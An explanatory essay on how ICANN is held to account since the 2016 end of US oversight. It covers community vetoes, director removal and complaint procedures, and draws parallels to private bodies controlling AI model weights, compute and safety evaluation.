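# Accountability design for private bodies that run critical AI infrastructure

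## What ICANN is, what changed in 2016, and which AI bodies resemble it

Accountability design means deciding who can demand an explanation from an institution, on what grounds, and what happens if the explanation is bad. Governments have long relied on elections, courts and auditors for this. Private bodies that run something the public depends on mostly lack these checks. Nobody outside votes for their directors, and their users often have no alternative.

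The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a private California non-profit that coordinates the top level of the internet's naming system. Until 2016, it did part of that work under a contract with the US government. When the government let the contract lapse, internal rules replaced it, and well-funded people with grievances have been testing those rules ever since. In artificial intelligence (AI), a handful of private organisations now decide who gets large-scale computing power, who may use the strongest models and whose safety tests count. People writing accountability rules for these organisations can learn from how ICANN's rules have performed.

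### The root, and the power to edit it

The domain name system (DNS) translates the names people use on the internet into the numerical addresses computers use to find one another. It reads each name from right to left. For a charity's site under .org, a computer that has no saved addresses first queries a root server, which directs it to the servers of the registry, the firm that runs .org. The registry's servers then direct it to the charity's own. The firms that sell names to the public are called registrars. Endings such as .org and .com are top-level domains, and the root zone file lists all of them with the addresses of their servers. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions consist of maintaining that file, along with the records of internet address blocks and of the numbers that technical protocols use.

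Most edits to the root are routine. For example, when a registry replaces a server, ICANN records the new address. But a top-level domain without an entry in the root doesn't exist for ordinary users, and neither does any name beneath it. Anyone can publish a rival root, but it would be of little use because two roots with different contents could send the same name to two different places. Nearly everybody therefore relies on the same root. Rosenzweig (2021), in *The IANA Transition at Five*, calls this a natural monopoly. He discloses that he consults for clients with a stake in the naming system and that he was openly sceptical of ICANN at the time of the handover.

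Shull, Twomey and Yoo (2017), in *Legal Mechanisms for Governing the Transition of Key Domain Name Functions*, separate the routine service from decisions that need what they call "superior power". They identify three clear cases of such decisions: recognising a new top-level domain, moving an existing one to another operator, and recognising a new regional internet registry, which distributes address blocks across a large part of the world. The notorious example is the transfer of a country's domain against its current operator's wishes. A service contract protects a customer against slow or sloppy work, but it gives much less protection against a decision to replace that customer, and none to an applicant who never had a contract. For such cases, they wanted an appeal to a review panel in addition to the contract.

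### A corporation without owners

Under its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), ICANN is a California non-profit public-benefit corporation, so it has no shareholders. Article 23 also rules out members as defined in California's corporations code, who would have statutory voting rights. The board of directors runs the organisation.

ICANN gets most of its money from fees paid by the registries and registrars it contracts with. The board sets those fees to recover ICANN's reasonable costs and build reserves. ICANN may not compete with these firms by acting as a registry or registrar itself. It has no shareholders to complain about waste, and the firms with the most reason to watch it closely are the ones that fund it and need contracts with it.

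### What the US government did, and why it stopped

The IANA work began as part of a research project that the US Defense Department paid the University of Southern California to run. In 1997 President Clinton directed the Commerce Department to privatise the naming system, and the following year private-sector groups formed the non-profit that became ICANN. From 2000 ICANN performed the IANA functions under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. The contract cost the government nothing. NTIA signed new contracts in 2001, 2003 and 2006, and in 2012 it held an open competition, which ICANN won.

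ICANN processed each request to change the root. NTIA checked that ICANN had followed the established procedure and authorised the change. Verisign, the American company that also runs .com, then edited the root zone file. NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016) calls the agency's role "limited and clerical in nature" and denies that the agency used any discretion over individual requests.

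That description fits the formal arrangement, but it may not capture how much power the government had over ICANN. Rosenzweig writes that this authority was arguably vast or limited, depending on one's perspective. The dispute over .xxx, a top-level domain for pornography, supports the "limited" view. In 2011 Lawrence Strickling, then the head of NTIA, wrote in a letter that the Obama administration did not support ICANN's decision on .xxx but would not reverse it unilaterally. Shull and colleagues cite the letter as a reason to call this side of the relationship largely symbolic. However, the contract expired every few years, and after 2012 everyone knew that the government could put it out to tender. A board that can lose its central job may behave better even if no one threatens it, and a count of interventions would miss that effect. It is unclear from the evidence how large the effect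 was.

The government had always described its role as temporary, and no statute had given NTIA the job. On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it would hand over its role, citing ICANN's maturity and growing international support for the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments all take part in decisions. Shull and colleagues give the political reason more bluntly, saying that the internet had become too important and too global for any one state to control. Under NTIA's four conditions, the plan had to support the multistakeholder model, keep the DNS secure and stable, meet the needs of those who use the IANA services, and keep the internet open. NTIA also ruled out in advance any plan to replace it with a government-led or intergovernmental body. This shaped the outcome more than the four conditions did, because it removed the obvious substitutes.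 Whatever replaced the US government had to be part of ICANN or its contracts.

Many people who took part in ICANN's work found that worrying. CircleID's *US Gov Announces Intent to Transition DNS Functions* (2014) carried an early warning from Milton Mueller, a professor at Syracuse University, that ICANN wants autonomy, as all organisations do, and that the internet community would need "countervailing forces" to keep it in check. CCWG-Accountability, a working group drawn from ICANN's own constituencies, spent more than a year working out what those forces should be. Its *Supplemental Final Proposal on Work Stream 1 Recommendations* (2016) described the US contract as an "accountability backstop" and argued that removing it called for another way to enforce decisions, including those the board disliked.

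Before the handover, the community had leverage because NTIA required its support, but it would lose that leverage afterwards. The working group therefore divided its proposed reforms into those that had to be in place, or at least firmly promised, before the contract ended and those that could wait. It let the second set wait only because it judged the first strong enough to force the rest through if ICANN's management resisted. The separate group that planned the handover of the naming work made its plan conditional on the accountability reforms. Rosenzweig urged the US Senate to go further and insist on a trial period before the government gave anything up irrevocably, but the Senate did not do so.

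The contract expired at the end of September 2016. ICANN (2016) announced the next day that internet users would notice no difference, which was right at the technical level. NTIA no longer checked root changes. According to NTIA's summary of the plan, that check was replaced by contracts with the direct customers of the IANA functions, agreed service levels and community-led reviews. For disputes over ICANN's wider conduct, the reforms created the Empowered Community, a legal association of five ICANN groups that can veto some board decisions and remove directors. They also strengthened the Independent Review Process, in which outside arbitrators rule on whether ICANN broke its own articles or bylaws.

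### The Mission clause and the bylaws that protect it

Arbitrators can only police a boundary if somebody has drawn one. The bylaws open with a Mission clause that gives ICANN four jobs:

- coordinating the names in the root, and the policies for registering names under generic top-level domains (those that, like .org, don't belong to a country)
- helping to coordinate the system of root servers
- allocating internet address blocks and network numbers at the topmost level
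- publishing the registries that technical standards bodies need for their protocols

Section 1.1(b) reads, in full, "ICANN shall not act outside its Mission." The working group meant the Mission to be a list of enumerated powers, so ICANN has no authority to do anything the bylaws leave out until the community agrees to add it.

ICANN also may not, beyond its listed jobs, impose rules on services that use the internet's identifiers or on the content those services carry. For example, it can decide who runs .org, but it has no general power to decide what a site under .org may publish. The worry is that a body controlling something others depend on can use that control to dictate what they do, and that other people will ask it to.

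The Mission clause has a large exception, however. Nobody may argue, in reconsideration or independent review, that the terms of certain contracts exceed the Mission. The exception covers the registry and registrar agreements in force on 1 October 2016, later agreements that don't differ materially from the standard forms of that date, and renewals. A party to one of these contracts can still challenge it on other grounds, such as what a term means. Since ICANN governs the industry mainly through contracts, the clause restrains new ventures much more than existing activities.

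A limit also does little if the body it binds can delete it. Before the reforms, two thirds of the directors could change any bylaw. They consulted others first in practice, but they had no duty to. The working group split the bylaws into two classes.

| | Standard Bylaws | Fundamental Bylaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public comment | Required | Required |
| Board vote | Two thirds of all directors | Three quarters of all directors |
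| Empowered Community | Can reject the change | Must approve the change |
| If the community does nothing | The change takes effect | The change fails |

The last row matters most. If the community does nothing, a Fundamental Bylaw stays as it is. The Fundamental class includes the Mission, the complaint procedures, the Empowered Community's powers and the amendment rules. The article on transparency covers such things as the publication of minutes and the notice ICANN must give before it adopts a policy. That whole article and the section on fees are Standard, so the board can rewrite them unless the community organises to stop it. Only the board can start a formal amendment of either class.

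Both procedures are in regular use. On 3 May 2026 the board approved changes of each kind. Jeffrey (2026) notified the five groups of the Standard change in *Notice of Board Approval of ICANN Standard Bylaws Amendment*, and it would pass if they did nothing. The Fundamental changes, which concerned the oversight of the IANA naming work, needed the groups' votes, and the Empowered Community (2026) certified its approval on 3 July. As of October 2025, the community had never rejected an amendment of either class, according to a discussion draft of ICANN's *Bylaws Playbook* (2025). That could mean the community's power to block amendments has little practical effect, or that the board avoids proposals it expects to lose. The second has happened at least once, in 2024, when ICANN dropped a proposal on when community groups could exempt matters from its accountability mechanisms after public comments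 showed little support.

### Accountability and capture

People use "accountability" for almost anything good about an institution. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it more narrowly, in a way that can be checked. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and "the actor may face consequences". In practice, this means asking to whom the actor is accountable, for what, by what procedure, and with what consequence.

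| | Under the US contract | Under the bylaws since October 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To whom? | NTIA | The Empowered Community, and complainants with standing (the right to bring a case) |
| For what? | Following procedure and performing the contract | Keeping to the Mission and the other bylaws |
| By what procedure? | A check on each root change, and periodic renewal | Vetoes, reconsideration, independent review, scheduled reviews |
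| With what consequence? | Loss of the contract | A blocked decision, a removed director, an adverse ruling |

Scholars disagree about the fourth question. Some count reporting and debate as accountability. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a formal or informal sanction, because without it the actor is only supplying information. His definition is more useful here because it excludes two things that institutions often offer instead of accountability. Transparency alone doesn't qualify, because publishing a document doesn't oblige any particular forum to examine it. Consultation doesn't qualify either, because it takes place before a decision, while accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

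The second question is also harder than it looks. Shull and colleagues use a definition from the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, in which accountability exposes and sanctions both the unauthorised use of power and decisions that those entitled to judge consider unwise or unjust. Arbitrators who compare ICANN's conduct with its bylaws can deal with unauthorised uses of power, but an unwise decision that follows the rules needs a different forum. Mashaw, in *Accountability and Institutional Design*, suggests that many fights about accountability are really about what an institution is for. ICANN at least states its purpose in its Mission clause.

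Capture means control or sustained steering of an institution by a group whose interests differ from those the institution ought to serve. A single lobbying win isn't capture, but dependence on one group's money or expertise can be enough, even without bribery. In 2016, NTIA wanted bylaws that would stop governments from taking over the DNS, while Rosenzweig also feared that ICANN would become a "corporate captive" of the registries that pay it. The bylaws address capture in one of ICANN's "Core Values". These rank below its "Commitments", because the board may balance one Core Value against another, whereas the Commitments should apply in every case. Accountability mechanisms don't guarantee protection either, because a group that gains control of the accountability forum also gains its powers.

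### Three kinds of AI body

The AI bodies most like a root operator are the companies that hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Whoever has the weights can run the model, copy it or withhold it. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, keeps its weights to itself and sells access on its own terms. Compute providers, such as Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, supply the chips or data-centre capacity on which developers train and run models. Evaluators test models or audit their developers and report what they find. METR, a non-profit based in California, does this for some of the most capable models. Its power is less direct, but it grows as more developers, customers and officials treat its verdicts as a reason to go ahead.

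All three are private bodies on which outsiders depend. A start-up may build its product on a model whose owner can change the terms, a laboratory may need capacity that a provider has promised to someone else, and the public relies on safety tests that it cannot repeat. Most of these outsiders have few ways to challenge a decision. Customers have rights under their contracts and the general law, but people who are affected without being customers usually have fewer, much like an applicant for a top-level domain with no ICANN contract. The resemblance has limits, most obviously that there is one DNS root but several AI developers.

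## Community vetoes and the power to remove directors

While the US contract lasted, the government could have given ICANN's central job to another organization. The 2016 reforms were meant to replace that threat with the powers of the Empowered Community, which can formally block ICANN's budget, reject bylaw changes and dismiss every director except the president. It has approved bylaw changes, but as of late 2026 it has never blocked a decision or removed a director.

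### Why the community is a designator

Under California law, the new body could become either a member or a designator of the non-profit corporation. A member has a wide set of legal rights over the corporation, while a designator has the right to choose and remove directors and few other legal rights.

The working group changed its mind twice about which legal structure to use. According to CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 01* (2016), a late draft with the lawyers' edits, the first plan would have made ICANN's constituent groups its members, and the second would have made a single association the sole member instead. In a 2015 draft, CCWG-Accountability preferred the second plan because it offered legal enforceability that an earlier designator plan lacked, and because the groups would not have to become legal persons. Commenters then objected that members have some statutory powers they cannot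 waive, including the power to dissolve the corporation. Whoever controlled the sole member might therefore have been able to dissolve ICANN, which coordinates the DNS root.

The final plan made the Empowered Community ICANN's "sole designator". California law guarantees only the community's power over directors, and its other powers come from the bylaws. The working group thought this was enough, because the board can't change those bylaws alone and the community could replace a board that ignored them.

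The Heritage Foundation's *Comment on the CCWG-Accountability Draft Proposal on Work Stream 1 Recommendations* argued instead for membership, which would by law have given the community the powers it wanted. In October 2015 the chair of ICANN's board, Steve Crocker, wrote that the board's concerns about a sole member also applied to a designator, according to the blog Domain Mondo (2015). The blog also reported that the committee that speaks for individual internet users withdrew its support for membership that month. That committee has since been the only group to try to use the community's powers against the board.

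The choice has probably mattered less than the debate over it suggests. A sole member would also have acted only when the constituent groups agreed. Its extra rights would have helped a united community against a defiant board, but ICANN has not yet had such a conflict.

The ICANN community's power to remove directors has strong legal backing. Under ICANN's bylaws, each director other than the president must, before joining the board, sign a letter accepting that the community may remove them at any time and for any reason. The letter includes a resignation that takes effect automatically on notice of removal. If the board resists, the community can go to court without first using ICANN's internal complaint procedures.

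The Empowered Community formally appoints all of the board's sixteen voting directors except the president, but it must appoint whomever the nominating bodies put forward. A separate Nominating Committee picks eight directors, and four of ICANN's groups pick the other seven.

### The five groups and the steps of a veto

The five Decisional Participants are:

- the Address Supporting Organization (ASO), which represents the regional internet registries and their communities
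- the Country Code Names Supporting Organization (ccNSO), made up of managers of country domains such as .nl
- the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), which brings together registries, registrars, businesses, trademark owners, internet service providers and non-commercial users
- the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), for individual internet users
- the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC)

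Each group has one vote, however many people or firms it represents. The Empowered Community has no staff or property, and its official address is ICANN's head office. Five representatives handle its paperwork, and they may act only as their groups instruct.

To reject a budget, a plan or a change to the Standard Bylaws, the community has to complete four steps:

1. ICANN notifies the groups of the board's decision. An individual then has 21 days to ask one of the groups to petition for rejection, and the group must accept within the same 21 days.
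2. The petitioning group has 7 more days to find a second group that supports it. If it finds none, the process ends.
3. ICANN holds a public forum, normally within the next 21 days, where the groups can question staff and directors. The forum itself decides nothing.
4. Each group has another 21 days to support the petition, object or abstain. Silence counts as abstention.

A full rejection can therefore take 70 days, or longer if the forum is held at one of ICANN's public meetings. A petition against a budget or plan must also be based on an issue that somebody raised during public comment, so a group can't introduce a new objection at the petition stage.

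The thresholds vary with the decision.

| Decision | Support needed to reach the forum | Support needed at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reject a budget, operating plan or strategic plan | Petitioner and one other group | Four of five groups |
| Reject a Standard Bylaw change | Petitioner and one other group | Three of five, with no more than one objection |
| Approve a Fundamental Bylaw change | None, because the forum is automatic | Three of five, with no more than one objection |
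| Remove a director chosen by the Nominating Committee | Petitioner and one other group | Three of five, with no more than one objection |
| Remove a director chosen by one of the groups | That group alone | Three quarters of that group |
| Remove the whole board except the president | Petitioner and two other groups | Four of five groups |

The bylaws also cap objections at one for decisions that need four groups in favour, but the cap has no effect there because only one group is left to object. It matters for decisions that need only three, because the other two groups can then stop the petition by objecting, though not by abstaining. If a bylaw change comes solely from one group's policy work, any rejection needs that group's support. If the board relied on formal consensus advice from governments, the GAC loses its vote on a challenge to that decision, and a four-group threshold falls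 to three.

Before a group accepts a petition to remove a single director, it must also invite the director and the board's chair to talk with the petitioner. If the attempt reaches a forum and then fails, nobody can try again to remove that director during the same term.

A group acting alone can impose only one sanction on the list, which is to dismiss a director it chose. That director probably already shares the group's concerns. The GAC doesn't choose any directors, so it can't impose any of the sanctions alone.

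Removing the whole board is much harder. The community has to name interim replacements when it delivers the recall notice, and permanent replacements must follow within 120 days. The groups would therefore have to agree on fifteen new directors as well as on removing the current ones.

### How hard the thresholds are to meet

Suppose one group has petitioned, and each of the other four supports the petition with probability *p*, independently of the rest. All four refuse with probability (1 − *p*)⁴, so at least one supports it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴, which is 76% when *p* = 0.3.

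The final count is harder. The petitioner is already in favour, so support from three of five groups requires winning over at least two of the other four. Support from four of five requires winning over at least three of the other four, which has probability 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴.

| Chance that each other group agrees | Finds a second supporter | Three of five support | Four of five support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
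| 10% | 34% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 76% | 35% | 8% |
| 50% | 94% | 69% | 31% |

These figures leave out objections. If every group that didn't support a petition objected to it, a three-group decision would in effect need four supporters, and the 35% would fall to 8%.

In this model, finding a second supporter is the easy step, but both real petitions failed at it. If *p* were 0.3 each time, the probability of two such failures would be only about 6%. Perhaps *p* was much lower. But real groups also don't decide independently, since they read the same documents, work to the same deadline and hear one another's arguments. If all four always made the same decision, the petitioner would find a second supporter only 30% of the time, and would then have everyone's support at the final count. Two petitions are far too few to distinguish between these explanations.

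### The petitions of June 2025 and June 2026

ALAC brought both petitions, and both concerned the board's postponement of the reviews of ICANN's performance that the bylaws require.

In the 2025 petition, ALAC wanted the community to ask the board to reconsider the delay to one of these reviews. This was among the community's mildest powers, since a successful request would only have made the board look at its decision again. ALAC had 21 days to find one other group to support the petition. Domain Incite's *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails* describes the petition as the first time any community group had tried to get the Empowered Community to use its powers.

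The ccNSO asked country-code managers for their views and received one comment, which asked what each option would cost and described one as "doing a whole load of nothing". The ccNSO Council (2025) decided against joining because it wanted a "review of reviews" to finish first. Domain Incite quotes the ccNSO calling the existing system a "vicious cycle" and urging the community to consider how many reviews it needed and how much work they took. The GNSO Council postponed its vote until August, after the deadline. Domain Incite found no public position from the ASO or the GAC.

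The 2026 petition sought to veto the Standard Bylaw change of 3 May, which would pause the overdue reviews for a limited time. ALAC objected in its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) that the board was rewriting an obligation after failing to meet it, and that the change could extend the delays by years. In *ALAC's Rejection Action Permission* (2026), Jonathan Zuck, who chairs ALAC, told the other groups that remaining in breach might be better than "sidestepping the bylaws in this way".

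None of them joined. The GNSO Council's *Motion Recorder* (2026) shows twenty votes against and none in favour, but the reasons varied. According to the minutes (GNSO Council, 2026), the registries said they broadly supported the amendment, while the internet service providers feared that a veto would undermine the team already redesigning the reviews. The registrars had not had time to form an official position. The non-commercial group supported some of ALAC's points but not the petition.

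The trademark lawyers' constituency came closest to agreeing with ALAC. Its statement, which Chew (2026) relayed in *GNSO Council has not supported the ALAC Rejection Action Petition*, backed ALAC's concerns in principle and conceded that the accountability measures negotiated in 2016 "have not yielded the results that we envisioned". But most of the members who gave a view preferred a pause with an end date to an open-ended breach. They also thought a veto might delay the reviews further.

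The country-code managers had similar doubts. In *Request for Community Input on ALAC Rejection Action Petition*, Copeland (2026) asked on 2 June for their views by 4 June. The head of SIDN, which runs .nl, replied on 5 June that the postponement had put ICANN in breach of its bylaws and exposed it to legal risk, and that the amendment would fix both problems. He said the Empowered Community had "ample measures" to respond if anybody misused the amendment later. Reynoso (2026), in *ALAC's Rejection Action Permission*, records that the ccNSO Council voted on 7 June and that its chair told ALAC the same day that the council would not join the petition. Nominet, which runs .uk, agreed with SIDN in an email dated 18 June, after the council had decided.

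The reason SIDN gives for not using the powers now would apply almost as well next time. It isn't wholly circular, because a later abuse might be clearer and unite more groups. But a community that saves its veto for a worse case needs some idea of what that case would look like.

The ASO had a simpler reason. The *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026) from the NRO, which coordinates the regional registries, reported that the ASO would not support the petition because no one in the registries' communities had written in favor of it. The GAC did not support it either, and the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) ended the process on 9 June. The notice names Zuck and the other four representatives.

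Lack of time hurt the petition, and ALAC was partly responsible. It delivered the petition on 1 June, the last permitted day, which left the other groups only a week to consult members around the world. More time probably wouldn't have changed the result, though, given the unanimous vote in the GNSO and the reasons the groups gave.

Both SIDN and the trademark lawyers accepted that ICANN was breaking its own bylaws, but they opposed the petition because they disliked the remedy. A court or arbitrator would have started with whether ICANN had broken a rule. The Empowered Community is a coalition whose members can agree that a rule has been broken and still decide to do nothing, so anyone who wants a ruling on the breach has to seek it elsewhere.

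### Approvals go much more smoothly

The community's power to approve Fundamental Bylaw changes has had a better record. The community held its first forum in June 2017, on a plan for a new board committee to handle complaints about the board's decisions. Digital Watch's *Empowered community's cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments* (2017) reports that the GNSO was still working out how to take part and that the GAC found the timetable difficult. In 2023 the community approved changes to the rules for reviewing the IANA naming work and moving it elsewhere, according to the news site BTW Media.

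The Empowered Community certified its most recent approval on 3 July 2026, after a process that overlapped with ALAC's failed veto. On 11 May, ICANN notified the groups of two Fundamental changes, one to the committee that monitors the IANA naming service for its customers and one to the periodic review of that service (ICANN, 2026). A month later, two days after ALAC's petition ended, the groups discussed the uncontested changes in a public forum, as a transcript shows (ICANN, 2026). BTW Media reports that four groups were in favour and the GAC abstained.

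The approvals show that five very different groups can give a formal answer on time, but they are weak evidence of how the process would work in a conflict. The board had consulted on these changes beforehand, and the forum was held automatically, so nobody had to recruit an ally to get one. In a rejection, the board has already made its decision, and opponents have to organise the challenge themselves.

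### Deterrent or out of reach?

No rejection, removal or recall has ever succeeded. Defenders of the design can argue that this shows it is working. The working group, CCWG-Accountability, intended formal action as a last resort and said in its final proposal that the process would offer many chances to settle a disagreement first.

The board may also avoid proposals it expects the community to veto. ICANN may have done this in 2024, when it dropped a proposal on exemptions from its accountability mechanisms. But an organisation that took consultation seriously would have dropped the proposal even without a veto, so it's hard to attribute much of the decision to the veto.

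The 2026 amendment suggests the opposite. ALAC objected during public comment, months before its petition, and says the board adopted few, if any, of its recommendations. The board showed no sign of fearing a veto by ALAC. The most plausible reading of the two cases is that the powers deter the board from decisions that would offend several groups at once, but do little for a group that objects alone.

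The groups' slow preparations also suggest that they haven't seen removal as a real possibility. The bylaws left each of them to write its own procedures. The GNSO's *Guidelines & Motion Templates*, which set out how its council would handle a petition to recall the board, came out in 2019, three years after the power took effect. Just to accept the petition, the council would need two thirds of each of its two houses, or three quarters of one and a majority of the other. Slides from the ccNSO in June 2026 still list its guidelines for removing directors and recalling the board as new. The ccNSO could still have pursued a removal without guidelines, but it would have lost time against a 21-day deadline.

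High thresholds make sense for removing a board, and they make it harder for a single interest to take over the process. The case for requiring a second supporter before the public forum is weaker. Both of ALAC's petitions ended before the board had to answer them in public, and the other groups had to decide whether to support them before they could hear that answer. ICANN could hold the forum before requiring a second supporter and keep the final thresholds as they are. But any one group could then summon directors and staff to a hearing whenever it disliked a budget or a bylaw change, so the bylaws would probably need to limit how often each group could do this.

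## How a complaint moves from reconsideration to independent review

Someone who wants a ruling on whether ICANN has broken its rules, and not just a vote by the community groups, has to use ICANN's complaint procedures. A complainant can go through all five.

| Procedure | Who decides | Test | Time allowed | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document request | ICANN staff | Whether the disclosure policy allows a refusal | Normally 30 days | ICANN |
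| Ombuds office | The Ombuds, who can only recommend | Whether someone received unfair treatment | 60 to 90 days for most complaints, after agreeing their scope | ICANN |
| Reconsideration | A board committee, then the board | Whether a decision broke ICANN's rules or rested on missing or false information | 135 days | ICANN, except for extraordinary costs |
| Negotiation | Nobody, since both sides must agree | None | None in the bylaws | Each side |
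| Independent review | Three outside arbitrators | Whether ICANN broke its articles or bylaws | Six months from filing | ICANN pays the panel, and each side pays its own lawyers |

A dispute over .name, a top-level domain for personal names, shows how the early stages work. People could originally buy only names of the form firstname.lastname.name. In July 2026 ICANN approved a plan by the registry, Verisign, to delete the remaining 22,000 or so and make the surnames available to others. By late September, owners had filed four requests for reconsideration, according to *"Time to lawyer up…" Anger grows over Verisign's .name bloodbath* (Murphy, 2026). One came from Patrik Fältström, a former chair of ICANN's security advisory committee, who has held stupid.domain.name since 2001. Another came from Neil Fraser, who fears that whoever gets his surname could recreate the email address he has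 used for 25 years and get into his bank and tax accounts.

### Documents and the Ombuds

Anyone can ask ICANN for unpublished documents under its Documentary Information Disclosure Policy. Staff may withhold them for reasons such as legal privilege, confidentiality and security, and a requester can challenge a refusal in independent review. Doytchin Spiridonov, the first .name owner to complain, objected that Verisign and ICANN had met privately for months about the plan. A complainant would want documents such as the notes of those meetings.

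However, a request for reconsideration is also due within 30 days, and BTW Media's *The reconsideration request that reviews process not power* points out that documents may take longer than that to arrive. Complainants generally can't add evidence later if they could have supplied it at the start. Once the board has ruled, they can ask for a recording and transcript of its discussion. These come too late for reconsideration but may help in an independent review.

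The board appoints the Ombuds to look into complaints that staff, directors or community groups have treated someone unfairly. The Ombuds can see internal records, mediate and recommend a remedy, but can't reverse a decision. The time limits in the table come from a new framework for the office, which went to the board in the same set of papers as ICANN's *Singapore Office Lease Renewal* (2026). The board approved the framework in June 2026, according to BTW Media's *The ombudsman without an order power*. Three quarters of all board members must vote to dismiss the Ombuds, but the board also sets the office's final budget. In a May 2025 survey that BTW Media cites, 80% of the office's past users said they would recommend it, but only 40% of respondents thought it was independent of the rest of ICANN.

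ICANN's Ombuds Office opened 248 tickets in the year to June 2025 and ruled 212 of them out of scope, according to *Harassment down, bitchiness up at ICANN* (Murphy, 2026). Only eight of the remaining 36 were complaints. The office's *FY 2025 Year in Review* classes the other 78% as inquiries or collaborative problem-solving, and the people involved handled most cases themselves. The number of cases in scope rose by half from the year before, which the Ombuds welcomes in *ICANN Ombuds Office Releases FY25 Annual Report* (Field, 2026) as a sign that people are asking for help earlier. But cases about unfairness stayed at 16, while cases about how people treat one another rose from seven to 20. The office seems to be getting busier mainly with quarrels among participants. Settling them is useful but does little to hold ICANN itself to account.

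Talking to the Ombuds also doesn't pause the deadline for a formal complaint, so a person who waits for the office to help can lose the right to reconsideration. At least one challenge to the office's own work has failed. In August 2025, Alan August requested reconsideration of an Ombuds report that he considered inaccurate. The board committee dismissed the request that October without ruling on its merits (ICANN, 2025).

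### Reconsideration by the board

Under ICANN's bylaws, anyone "materially affected" by something the board or staff did, or failed to do, can request reconsideration. The complainant must show harm and at least one of three faults:

- the decision contradicted ICANN's Mission, Commitments, Core Values or policies
- ICANN ignored material information, unless the complainant could have supplied it at the time and didn't
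- ICANN relied on false or inaccurate information

The 30 days start when ICANN publishes the resolution and its reasons for a board decision, or when the complainant learned of the decision, or should have, for a staff decision. The staff rule helps the .name owners, because registrars apparently only began telling them around 28 August, weeks after ICANN approved the plan.

The Board Accountability Mechanisms Committee, which has three to seven directors, first checks whether a request qualifies and can dismiss it without considering the merits. If the committee doesn't dismiss the request, the Ombuds has 15 days to evaluate it, and the committee then has 30 days to make a recommendation. The complainant has 15 days to submit a rebuttal of up to ten pages. The board then decides, and it doesn't have to follow the committee's recommendation.

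The board's briefing papers in ICANN (2026) give the history of Request 25-2, which concerned how ICANN's compliance staff had handled a complaint. ICANN's page for the request is dated 11 November 2025. The Ombuds evaluated the request on 21 December, and the committee made its recommendation on 5 February 2026. The committee's chair presented the request to the board, as ICANN's minutes record, and the board denied it on 8 March. The process took about four months, so the timetable can work.

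Success is much rarer. ICANN's public register, *Requests for Reconsideration*, lists 40 requests from the start of 2017 to Spiridonov's in July 2026, or 54 including 2016. There were 46 in 2014 alone, when applicants and governments were fighting over new top-level domains. The register marks three of the 40 as withdrawn but doesn't show how the others ended.

Outcomes are easier to find from 2021 onwards. BTW Media's summary of the committee's annual reports for 2021 to 2024 lists nine summary dismissals, one denial on the merits and two withdrawals. ICANN's *2025 Reconsideration Requests* (2025) adds the August dismissal, and CADE's *ICANN Board rejects reconsideration requests in domain dispute cases* reports that the board denied two requests in March 2026.

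| Outcome, 2021 to March 2026 | Requests |
| --- | --- |
| Dismissed without a ruling on the merits | 10 |
| Denied on the merits | 3 |
| Withdrawn | 2 |
| Granted | 0 |

This tally leaves out at least one request from 2024 that was still pending when the committee reported. It also doesn't prove that the committee is biased, since some of the requests were hopeless. Two of the failed requests, for example, came from the vaccine maker Zydus. It wanted ICANN to undo a domain dispute ruling by the World Intellectual Property Organization, which ICANN doesn't control. Ten of the 13 requests that ended in a decision failed before anyone ruled on their substance, so the figures are very weak evidence of how the board treats a strong case.

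Spiridonov's request received a fuller review. The Ombuds and the committee both confirmed that ICANN had known the plan would delete 22,000 domains, so it could hardly have ignored that fact. The Ombuds added that the loss was not a significant security, stability or competition problem. Murphy expected the board to reject the request. When ICANN has understood and accepted a harm, a complainant has to identify a rule that the decision broke, and arguing that it was unfair to them may not be enough.

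A board that reviews its own decision can get the records quickly and correct a mistake, but it relies on much the same advice as before. Applicants for .hotel, who later took ICANN to court, called the procedure a "sham" because ICANN's staff lawyers advise the board on complaints about positions those lawyers drafted. The applicants also complained that the Ombuds had stepped aside from every request about the expansion of top-level domains, which removed the only outside opinion.

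### Negotiation, and how grant decisions became exempt

The trademark lawyers in the GNSO took a complaint one stage further. ICANN had about $220 million from top-level domain auctions to give away as grants. The community group that designed the grant programme feared that rejected applicants would tie up the money in legal disputes, so it recommended amending the Fundamental Bylaws to exempt grant decisions from reconsideration and independent review. The board agreed in June 2022.

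In October 2023 the board changed its mind and decided that the programme's terms would require applicants to give up their right to complain. The trademark lawyers objected that a contract with applicants wouldn't bind their competitors, who could still challenge an award. More importantly, ICANN would be disabling an accountability mechanism without the community's consent.

The Intellectual Property Constituency (2023) asked for reconsideration, arguing that the board had violated its procedural rights and that this was enough harm to give it standing, the right to bring a complaint. The committee disagreed and dismissed the request, partly because the group had only speculated about future harm. DiBiase (2024) protested on behalf of the GNSO Council, in *Concerns Regarding the Board's Summary Dismissal of the IPC's Request for Reconsideration*, that the board had avoided the substance.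 The Council had earlier urged the board not to settle for a "legalistic 'win'".

The group then entered ICANN's "cooperative engagement process", an informal negotiation that usually comes before independent review. The process is voluntary and either side can end it, but a claimant who doesn't take part in good faith and then loses the independent review must pay all of ICANN's reasonable costs, including legal fees. Susan Payne, one of the group's representatives, told the GNSO Council in May 2024 that no other constituency could afford to join the original request. The Council also discussed asking the Empowered Community to bring an independent review, for which ICANN would have to pay both sides' legal fees. Nobody had ever used that power, and it would have needed the support of several groups.

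By then the board had also proposed the bylaw amendment that it dropped later in 2024. The text was so broad that ICANN could have used it to exempt other programmes. Only ALAC supported it. Becky Burr, a director, told the Council that the text was "not going to pass the Empowered Community" and that the board would have to revisit it. Her remark is better evidence of the community's veto power than the hostile public comments, which the board was free to ignore. But it concerns a Fundamental Bylaw, and the community can block changes to those by doing nothing.

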